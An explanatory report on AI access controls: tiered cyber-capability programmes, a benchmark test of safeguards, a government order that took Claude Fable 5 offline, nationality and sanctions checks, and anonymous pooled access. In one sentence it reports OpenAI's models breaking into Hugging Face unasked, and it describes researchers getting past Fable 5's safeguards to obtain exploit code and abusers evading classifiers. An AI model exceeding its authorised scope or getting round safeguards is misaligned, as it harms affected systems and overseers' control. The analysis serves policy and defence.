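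Approval for OpenAI's cyber programme doesn't include zero data retention. Projects with zero data retention generally also need Private Safety Processing to use the company's strongest cyber model, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI had warned in April that it might limit some capabilities where it can't see how customers use them, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

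### What happened when Anthropic tested the tiers

Anthropic tested the access tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges that measure whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each tier's safeguards, for 50 trials per tier.

| Level of access | Trials the safeguards blocked | Trials the model completed |
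|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model's success rate was 67.6% without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat, and 68% with Red Team Access, so the safeguards made almost no difference to an approved red team. The 16 trials that failed did so because the model wasn't capable enough.

The Defense Access result is more interesting because that tier is supposed to help people analyse attacks without helping them carry one out. The safeguards stopped 92% of the trials. The four attacks that succeeded may all come from one or two challenges that the safeguards handle badly, because attempts at the same challenge have a lot in common. An attacker who wanted that kind of operation would then have a much better chance than 8%, and one who wanted something else would have almost none.

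Fifty trials is also a small sample. Even if 5.8% of attempts by unapproved users got through, all 50 would be blocked about one time in 20. If the five attempts at each challenge always had the same outcome, there would be only 10 independent results, and even a true rate of 26% would produce no failures about one time in 20. The actual rate is probably much lower, but this test can't establish that.

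The results are good evidence that the switch works, because Claude does far more for an approved red team than for a stranger. They are weaker evidence about the blocks meant to remain. Red Team members shouldn't be able to deploy ransomware, for example, but the safeguards blocked none of the 50 Red Team trials, so the challenges evidently didn't test that limit. The test also doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate defensive work, though Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

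The test's main limitation is that it starts after Anthropic has approved the user, so it doesn't measure how well the company vets applicants. Suppose ten criminal front organisations apply for Red Team Access and Anthropic's reviewers catch nine. The tenth gets a model that completes two-thirds of these operations without interruption. The most important question about the programme is how many such applicants the reviewers would catch. The way to find out would be to submit fake applications with convincing documents and count how many are approved.

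### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI split its Trusted Access for Cyber programme into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and is open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks and exploit development, and only organisations can apply.

OpenAI's tiers work differently from Anthropic's because OpenAI changes the model as well as the safeguards around it. OpenAI screens cyber requests to its general models with a separate system, and Blue members can bypass much of that screening. These models still refuse some requests because OpenAI trained them to. To get past those refusals, a user needs a model that OpenAI trained for security work and offers only through Red.

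OpenAI measured the difference with a set of sensitive requests, such as requests to get around a login or to chain several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose requests for this table that mostly belong to Red's work, so Blue's very poor result is little evidence of how it handles malware analysis or patch checking. The jump from 57.3% to 95.0% matters more to red teams. Security researchers had complained that the earlier cyber model kept refusing them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI was still turning down a large share of these researchers' requests after verifying them.

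Blue's benefits also don't extend to some of OpenAI's newer models. Members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same safeguards for them as for everyone else. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, this means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI is working on loosening Astra's safeguards for Blue members. Until it does, they have to choose between a stronger model that refuses more and a weaker one that refuses less, a choice Anthropic's Defense members don't face.

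Individuals need the ID check and hardware passkey already described. For an organisation, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. Red also requires single sign-on. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users who log in through ChatGPT must also switch it on themselves. An approved programmer who is only fixing a web page therefore keeps the ordinary safeguards, a sensible precaution in case a thief or a malicious web page takes control of the session.

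On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which only Red members with separate approval can use. By default, their software can reach it only from internet addresses they have registered. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays two press reports that show why OpenAI is so careful with the model. CyberScoop reported that it found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. TechCrunch described the Linux work as patches for 948 potential issues. Writing exploits is quite different from writing patches, but 948 of either would be a very large number for a human team.

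Vetting users doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, so an operator that opens a restricted capability has to trust both the customer and the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company asking them to. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set, and the training included a simulation of that incident. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

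### Google and biology

Google restricts entire models to defenders it has vetted, as with Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind Program. This is simpler to enforce than Anthropic's method because nobody has to decide which requests a classifier should allow, but it keeps the model's harmless abilities from everyone else.

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in all three tiers, so a verified red team gets no extra help with biological viruses. OpenAI also treats biology as a separate danger, rating its GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk as well as for cybersecurity.

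Biology poses the same basic problem as cybersecurity, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might ask the same question about a virus. But an access programme for biology has to rely on different evidence. A hospital can make a test attack on its own network legitimate by agreeing to it, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. The operator could instead ask which laboratory the applicant works in, whether it has the right containment for the organism, and whether the institution's safety committee has approved the project.

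Mistakes are also harder to undo in biology than in cybersecurity. If a criminal gets an exploit from a model, the software's maker can still patch the flaw. But once someone has a dangerous biological recipe, closing their account won't take it back. It would therefore make sense for operators to admit fewer people to biology programmes than to cyber programmes, and to open narrow topics one at a time.

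### Do small defenders lose out?

TechCrunch reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a point, because attackers need no approval to use such models, while independent testers can't apply for the higher tier at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Self-employed testers find it hard to qualify at all. A freelancer with a registered one-person firm can't meet Anthropic's requirement of two certified testers, so she needs one of the other credentials in her firm's name, such as a recent CVE credit. If she has spent the last three years on confidential tests for small clinics that can't afford a larger firm, she may have nothing public to show.

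The operators can reply that the lower tiers are open to her and that Anthropic aims to answer in two days. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in credits for defenders (*Daybreak*), and nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations can apply for a share (*Apply for Daybreak access credits*). Anthropic has set up a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security.

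This works well for a hospital that wants to find and fix flaws in its own software, although credits don't pay for the staff who install the patches. It doesn't help the freelancer much, because she needs permission more than credits. An operator could keep its standards and still help her by accepting a client's confirmation of a particular test and opening the capability for that client's systems for a week. Checking each job would take more work than checking each firm, but it would test authorisation more directly than a certificate does.

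### Do the rules favour Americans?

Anthropic vets applicants for Specialized Access with the US government, which may make a foreign power company hesitate, even one in a closely allied country. To apply, the company has to tell Anthropic which critical systems it wants to attack, and so presumably reveal something about their weaknesses to another country's government. Some of the credentials Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access come from national schemes, such as Britain's CHECK and America's FedRAMP, which a good firm in Kenya or Peru may never have had a reason to join.

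The programmes are also open to non-Americans. In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries and said it planned to expand it further. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts international evidence, including the ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate and CVE credits, and mentions joint review with the US government only for the highest tier.

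These examples show that foreign institutions can get access, but NATO is not a typical applicant. They are poor evidence of whether an independent researcher could get access from a country without close ties to the US government. That researcher's best chance is probably Defense Access, which mainly requires an ID and a description of the work.

### Who decides who counts as a defender?

A private company that controls access to the best security tools can affect which security firms succeed. It could favour its own partners or turn away a researcher who has embarrassed it, and whoever lost out might never learn why. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI warns that even a signed contract doesn't guarantee approval. It considers, among other factors, whether an applicant can "strengthen the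 broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion vague enough for a reviewer to justify almost any decision.

OpenAI argues that identity checks make access less arbitrary. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of the company's plans, describes the aim as democratising access through objective KYC checks. This is a reasonable defence of the ID check itself, since whether a passport is genuine is a factual question. But the reviewer must still make the harder judgement of whether the user's work is legitimate and important enough.

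Anthropic's published list of accepted evidence is a better safeguard against favouritism, because an applicant with a CVE credit and a rejection letter has a specific complaint. Rejected applicants keep access to the public models and any lower tier, and can reapply after seven days. But the new application also goes to Anthropic, so reapplying helps someone who forgot a document much more than someone the company dislikes.

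Operators cannot avoid using some discretion when they judge applications. If they published every detail of how they decide, criminals would use it as a guide, and if reviewers could not override the rules, any front company with the right papers would get in. Operators could still publish how many applicants they approve and reject in each tier and country, and let an outside auditor read a sample of the rejections. Outsiders could then see whether small firms and foreign researchers are rejected more often, and the auditor could judge whether those rejections were justified.

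## Limiting access by nationality, location or government order

Operators also turn people away because of their location, their citizenship or who owns their company, even when they intend no harm. Operators set some of these rules, and governments set others. To apply them, an operator needs information that an email address and a payment card don't provide. In June 2026 Anthropic didn't know its users' nationality, and it had to switch off its two most powerful models for everyone.

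### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

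At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

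That night Anthropic disabled both models for all users and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every other model it tested, including one of its own smallest, could write the same exploit code.

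Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 only. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

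By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. None of the published terms requires a nationality check, although Spencer Fane notes that the detailed commitments have not been disclosed. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Its letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

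### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on export-control law. Its deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who chats with Fable 5 receives answers, not a copy of the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't adequately cover it.

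The government could reply that distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers the government's case more plausible for particular dangerous answers, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item.

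Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government withdrew it a week later. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that remotely supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule doesn't require chatbot operators to check their users' nationality.

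### What each piece of evidence proves

In US export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any company incorporated abroad. This differs from the everyday meaning of "foreigner", and an operator can't reliably tell who is a foreign person from most of the information it already holds.

Suppose Claire, a French engineer, lives in Chicago on a work visa. Her phone number, bank card, network address and driving licence are all American, but under the order she was a foreign person. She would stop being one if she got a green card, even though her passport would still be French. Tom, a US citizen, has moved to Lyon and has a French phone number, bank card and network address. He isn't a foreign person, but the letter also required a licence to export the models to any destination, so serving him in Lyon might have broken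 the order too. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's legal status and location.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | The real location of anyone using a VPN, and everyone's citizenship |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | Where the user lives now, and their citizenship |
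| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | Who is using the account, and where |
| US driving licence | Name, date of birth and usually an address | Citizenship, in most states |
| Passport | Citizenship of the country that issued it | Where the holder lives, other citizenships, US permanent residence |
| Company registration | Where the company is incorporated | Who owns it, and who works there |
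| Ownership records | Who officially holds the shares | Whether someone else stands behind those owners |

Many Americans would use a driving licence for an ID check. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most states the licence doesn't record citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get one. An operator could therefore know a user's real name and have their face on file without knowing whether an order based on nationality applied to them.

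### Why a company account hides its employees

The problem is worse with business customers. Suppose a Texas software firm with an enterprise contract has 400 employees, 60 of whom are foreign citizens on visas. The operator can confirm from the firm's registration that it is American, but the firm's account would still have given a foreign person access each time one of those 60 employees used Fable 5.

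The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that employees can reach a model without opening the chatbot, through internal tools, coding software and automated agents that call the API. If a Canadian engineer at a Texas company uses a code-review tool built on Claude, the operator sees only the company's API key. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every such connection and work out which foreign staff could use it.

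The firm can do this more easily than the operator, because US employers must check every new hire's right to work. It could give the operator a list of eligible employees and restrict access to named seats. The operator would have to trust the list, and the firm would have to treat colleagues in the same job differently because of their immigration status.

Anthropic had this problem with its own staff. Rozenshtein notes that controls on the model itself could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by the online law journal Just Security, cites a 2023 estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, which gives an idea of how many people such a rule might affect.

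Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided the problem by exempting named organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to establish which organisation held an account, which it could do with an ordinary business check.

### The GPT-5.6 customer list

OpenAI used a similar list for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it offered the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI didn't publicly name any of the roughly 20 approved customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

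Accounts differ on how much control the government had. The Information reported that Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". But a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", and cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licences for AI models. The official may be right about the law, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a rival's models offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

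OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had argued from the start that such an access process should not become the long-term default, because the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users and the people who defend networks. A secret list also makes mistakes hard to correct. A hospital that didn't get access couldn't tell whether the government had rejected it, OpenAI had left it out, or nobody had considered it.

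### The operators' own country and ownership bans

Operators were excluding countries long before these orders. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, which includes Afghanistan, and may block or suspend an account used from any country not on it, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Travellers to these countries may have trouble logging in, even after they return. An earlier version of the page said that OpenAI would also block customers whose payment method came from an unsupported country.

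Access limits mainly depend on a user's location rather than nationality. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China, so a German subscriber can lose access on a trip to Shanghai, while a Chinese citizen living in Berlin can use ChatGPT normally.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has also banned companies controlled from an unsupported region such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. The ban, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in such regions. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a parent company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad would find this pressure hard to resist.

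Indirect ownership can be difficult to trace. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The Shanghai company's indirect share of the Singapore firm is only 36% (60% of 60%), but the Shanghai company still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's rule is about control, so it would probably cover this firm. To discover who controls the firm, Anthropic would need ownership records from Dubai as well as Singapore, and some countries don't make such records public.

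OpenAI and Google, by contrast, both confirmed in July that they had supplied AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The Pentagon has accused all three parent companies of links to China's military, but the sales were legal because US rules didn't generally restrict such companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It added, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access" (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*).

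Anthropic's ban is easier to defend on security grounds, because an operator that monitors a subsidiary still can't see what the parent company does with the answers. But the ban didn't keep out Alibaba, which Anthropic says ran the largest known distillation campaign through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The operator can at least identify, monitor and cut off a subsidiary that buys access openly.

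### Screening against sanctions lists

Many sanctions are narrower than a country ban in that they name particular people and companies. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the main American lists. A company screens a customer by comparing their name, date of birth and country with the entries. A Russian or Arabic name can be written in several ways in English, so the software has to allow for different spellings, which means it also flags innocent people with similar names.

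Suppose 0.1% of an operator's 10 million users have a name close to one on a sanctions list. The operator gets 10,000 alerts, almost all of them mistaken. It could clear most of them by comparing dates of birth, but only if it has reliable ones. Without verification, the operator compares the list with whatever the user typed, and a sanctioned person can type another name. Screening therefore benefits more directly from an ID check than most other safeguards do.

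When a customer is a company, the operator also needs to know who owns it, which the operator can't tell from a registration number alone. OFAC treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people together own at least half of it, so two such people with 25% each are enough.

A government might also try to restrict access to a whole model under sanctions law, since OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Harvard Law Review considers sanctions law an even weaker basis than export law for an order like the one against Fable 5. One reason is that the statute behind the sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers.

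### Would a nationality check have kept Fable 5 online?

The best argument for verifying nationality is that an operator could then obey an order that covers only some nationalities without shutting everyone out. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew. Many of them were Americans, whom the order didn't target.

The checks that operators use today would have preserved very little of that access. Suppose 3 million of an operator's 10 million accounts belong to US citizens and permanent residents. If 2% of those 3 million people have passed an ID check, and half of that 2% used a passport or green card, the operator can prove the status of 30,000 people. It faces criminal penalties for serving a foreign person, so it has to treat everyone else as foreign and cut off 99% of the people it could legally serve.

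To keep the other 2.97 million online, the operator would have needed proof from all of them before the letter arrived. This would have been a universal check, and stricter than usual because it couldn't have accepted most driving licences. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that even then an American could pass the model's answers on to a foreigner.

Christakis, a law professor, argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that officials wanted Fable 5 offline for everyone, not just for foreigners. According to press reports he cites, they first asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily. He thinks they singled out foreigners because export law was the strongest tool they had, and it applies only to foreign persons. He doubts they had a similarly quick way to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

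If Christakis is right, a reliable nationality check would have protected Americans from a shutdown that the government had no clear power to order directly. But nationality is a poor proxy for risk, however the operator checks it. The supposed danger would have remained, because an American criminal could have kept using the same bypass, while a French hospital's security team would have lost a tool for finding its own weaknesses.

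### Whether verification invites more orders

The argument against collecting nationality is that a government will find it easier to demand that foreigners be excluded once operators can easily exclude them. The Fable shutdown harmed Americans, and many of them fought it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter opposing the order. Four members of the House, from both parties, demanded to know its legal basis and the criteria for lifting it (Members of Congress (2026)). An American company sued. If only foreigners had lost access, most of these people would have had less reason to object, and the order might well have lasted longer than 18 days.

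US banks' customer checks, built to fight financial crime, are a recent example of an identity system acquiring a new purpose. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), a June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury to propose rules under which banks could, in some cases, seek information about customers' immigration status and permission to work. The government is asking for more information because banks already have the staff and procedures to collect it, though it presents the change as a way to assess the risk of fraud.

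In June, when Anthropic's new privacy policy appeared around the time of the order, some Claude users also suspected that the company would use ID checks to admit only US citizens. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, replied that the policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to Gizmodo. The timing supports him, since Anthropic had introduced the checks in April, but his answer doesn't cover what a future government might ask for.

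However, the government issued the order even though Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. Not knowing users' nationalities therefore doesn't prevent such a demand and may make the damage worse. The lists for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 also show that a government can restrict access quite precisely using only the names of business customers, which operators already have.

Still, it seems unjustified to ask millions of ordinary chatbot users to prove their citizenship every year in case of an order that may never come and that a court might overturn. It makes more sense to verify organisations, and to check individuals closely only where access is unusually sensitive. US rules on weapons data already work roughly this way for employees. According to Just Security, a company can share some of this data with foreign staff after screening them for regular travel to certain countries,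 business ties there and contact with those countries' agents. Such a review is practical for a few hundred researchers at an AI company, and it covers a person's conduct as well as their nationality.

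## Pooled anonymous access and the controls that remain

An operator can enforce rules about quotas, nationality or restricted capabilities only on users it can tell apart. Many people reach a model through an intermediary, a company or person that buys access from the operator and passes it on. The operator may then see only the intermediary, though how much it sees varies a lot with the type of intermediary.

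### One question, five routes

Priya, a nurse, wants to ask Claude how to get treated for an addiction without her employer finding out.

Priya could ask through Duck.ai, a chatbot service from the search company DuckDuckGo with free and paid versions. DuckDuckGo receives her question, removes her network address and other identifying details, and forwards the text to Anthropic. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the request appears to come from DuckDuckGo. By default, DuckDuckGo doesn't store the chat. Anthropic has agreed to delete it after replying, with exceptions for short-term caching, legal duties and combating malicious use. Unless she typed her name into the question, neither company should be able to tell later that she asked it.

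She could also use a marketplace such as OpenRouter or Poe, which offers many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter knows which account sent the question and relays the text to the model. When a model company requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends it a hash, a hard-to-reverse code computed from the identity. The company can then recognise the same OpenRouter account next week without learning whose it is.

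Or Priya might open a health app built on Claude's API. The app has her login and perhaps her medical history. Anthropic sees the developer's API key, the text the app sends, and a code that stands for Priya if the developer includes one.

If that developer buys Claude from a cloud company, the operator may see even less. Under an older version of Anthropic's terms for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon notified Anthropic of harmful content and told it how much a customer used the service, but the usage data didn't include the customer's content. Anthropic now asks for more data when the work is sensitive, and members of its cybersecurity programme who use Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model.

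Finally, if Anthropic doesn't serve Priya's country, she might pay an unauthorised reseller. The reseller gives her a key to its own server, which sends her question through one of the accounts the reseller controls. The reseller can read, store or alter everything that passes through the server. Anthropic sees an account that appears to belong to someone else, probably in a country it does serve. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that forbids customers to resell access "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit resale.

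### What the operator loses

The table compares a verified account with two kinds of pool. In the first, all requests look alike. In the second, the intermediary attaches a stable label to each end user's requests.

| Control | Verified account | Pool without labels | Pool with a label for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | One limit per person | One limit for everybody together | One limit per label, which a user can escape with a new account |
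| Restricted capability | Open to approved people | Open to the whole pool or closed to it | Usually closed, because a label says nothing about the user's job |
| Country limits | The operator can check documents and network address | The operator sees the intermediary's location | The same, unless the intermediary reports each user's country |
| Bans | The person | The intermediary and all its users | The label |
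| Investigation | One person's requests, where the operator keeps them, and a name | A mixture of everyone's requests | One user's requests, and a name if the intermediary has it |
| Notice to a harmed user | Direct contact | A message to the intermediary, which may not know whom to tell | A message that the intermediary can pass on |

The last row matters when something goes wrong. If an operator discovers that a fault exposed some conversations, it can email the account holders it knows, but in a pool without labels it can tell only the intermediary. DuckDuckGo could then post a general warning, but it couldn't look up Priya, because it designed the service so that it wouldn't know she had used it.

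### One abuser among 50,000

Suppose the health app has 50,000 users. All but one are honest and send 20 requests a month each. The remaining user wants instructions for making a toxic chemical and tries 60 differently worded requests. The operator's classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

The honest users trigger about 1,000 mistaken flags a month, and the abuser triggers about 57 genuine ones. Without labels, the operator sees roughly 1,057 flags from one customer and can't tell that a single person is behind 57 of them. It can refuse each flagged request, but he can simply try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

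1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

To stop him from trying, the operator has to cut off the app and its 49,999 honest users. A simple rule, such as cutting off any app after three flags, wouldn't work because the honest users alone would trigger three flags in about two hours.

With labels, the same rule becomes reasonable. If the operator blocks any label that gets three flags in a month, the abuser has about a 14% chance of getting an answer before the block, because the classifier would have to miss one of his first three requests. The rule would block roughly one honest user every year and a half. That estimate assumes false flags fall at random, which is too optimistic, since a poisons specialist would probably trigger the classifier far more often than other users.

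| What the operator blocks | Abuser's chance of at least one answer | Honest users cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests only | 95% | None |
| The whole app, after three flags | Very low | 49,999 |
| A label, after three flags | 14% | About one every 18 months |
| A label, but the abuser opens 20 accounts | 95% | About one every 18 months |

The last row shows the main weakness of labels. An abuser who can open 20 accounts with the app gets 20 labels, which leaves the operator no better off than it was without labels. How well labels work therefore depends on how hard the app makes it to open a new account.

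### How labels work in practice

OpenAI's label is called a safety identifier, and a developer sends the same one with every request from a given user. If that user seems to be breaking the rules, OpenAI may first delay the answer while it runs more checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models, and it currently cannot unblock one. It asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If requests from across a developer's organisation repeatedly look dangerous, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, then withdraws the organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days.

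OpenAI only recommends user labels, but developers have a strong reason to use them. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation without labels can temporarily lose all its access after suspicious activity on OpenAI's cyber models. If the organisation uses labels, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Anthropic has a similar optional field, which it "may use" to detect abuse, and tells developers not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in it.

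Labels can also pass through several intermediaries. Vercel, a cloud company for web developers, runs a gateway that forwards requests to many models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway passes the developer's label to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in whichever field that company uses, even when the model runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud. For visitors who haven't signed in, Vercel suggests using a code for the session. This offers some control, but a blocked visitor may be able to get around the block by starting a new session.

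A label may be less anonymous than it looks. OpenAI suggests making it by hashing the user's email address or internal ID. A casual reader can't recognize a hashed email address, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, and an operator has the addresses of its own account holders. A developer can prevent this by using a random code for each user, or by mixing a secret into the hash.

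The operator also has to trust the intermediary to label its users honestly. A reseller working for a distiller could attach a new label to every few requests, so that one customer looked like thousands of light users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to govern models in use and finds a commercial basis for 15 of them today. Those 15 are ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user's capabilities are modest. Labels likewise help a developer deal with bad users, but do very little if the developer itself is dishonest.

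### Limits, contracts and stored conversations

An operator that gets no labels can still limit the whole pool. If it allows the health app a million requests a month, each of the app's 50,000 users can make 20 on average. Someone who sends 100,000 uses up the share of 5,000 people, which gives the developer a reason to find and stop them. A pool limit works reasonably well against bulk misuse, but it doesn't stop a person who needs only one dangerous answer.

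The operator can also pass its rules down by contract. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms requires customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their users follow Anthropic's acceptable use policy. DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* copies the model companies' rules. Duck.ai users may not write malware, evade rate limits or train an AI model with the service, and DuckDuckGo may suspend anyone who does.

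DuckDuckGo would struggle to enforce those terms after the fact, though. According to the same document, no one, including DuckDuckGo, can tell who submitted a prompt. If Anthropic complained about a request from last week, DuckDuckGo apparently couldn't find the sender. It can still block prompts as they arrive, but a contractual duty to remove offenders is much more useful when the intermediary has accounts to remove.

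Reading stored conversations is more useful against attacks that unfold over several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it planned to require 30 days of data retention on its most capable models. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose a real risk to its business. Duck.ai offers Claude models up to Opus 5.5 but not Fable or Mythos. DuckDuckGo doesn't explain the omission, but a service that promises quick deletion couldn't easily offer a model that requires 30-day retention.

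*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Automated checks examine related requests together and report the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share the conversation, for example to appeal.

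Both approaches work less well on an unlabelled pool. If one person asks for a harmless-looking step each week, the operator has to recognise four or five of their requests among the million that the app sends in a month. Stored text helps the operator search, but it still has to guess which requests came from the same person.

Cutting off the intermediary is the last resort. Threatening to do so is often more useful, because an intermediary that could lose access to the model within a week will usually want to find the abuser itself.

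### When a security firm has clients

A security firm that uses a model on behalf of clients is also an intermediary, and the capability it pools is dangerous. Membership of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally covers only work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure, so the firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. What Anthropic allows depends mainly on whether the customer can steer the model.

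| Type of offering | Example | What the client can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
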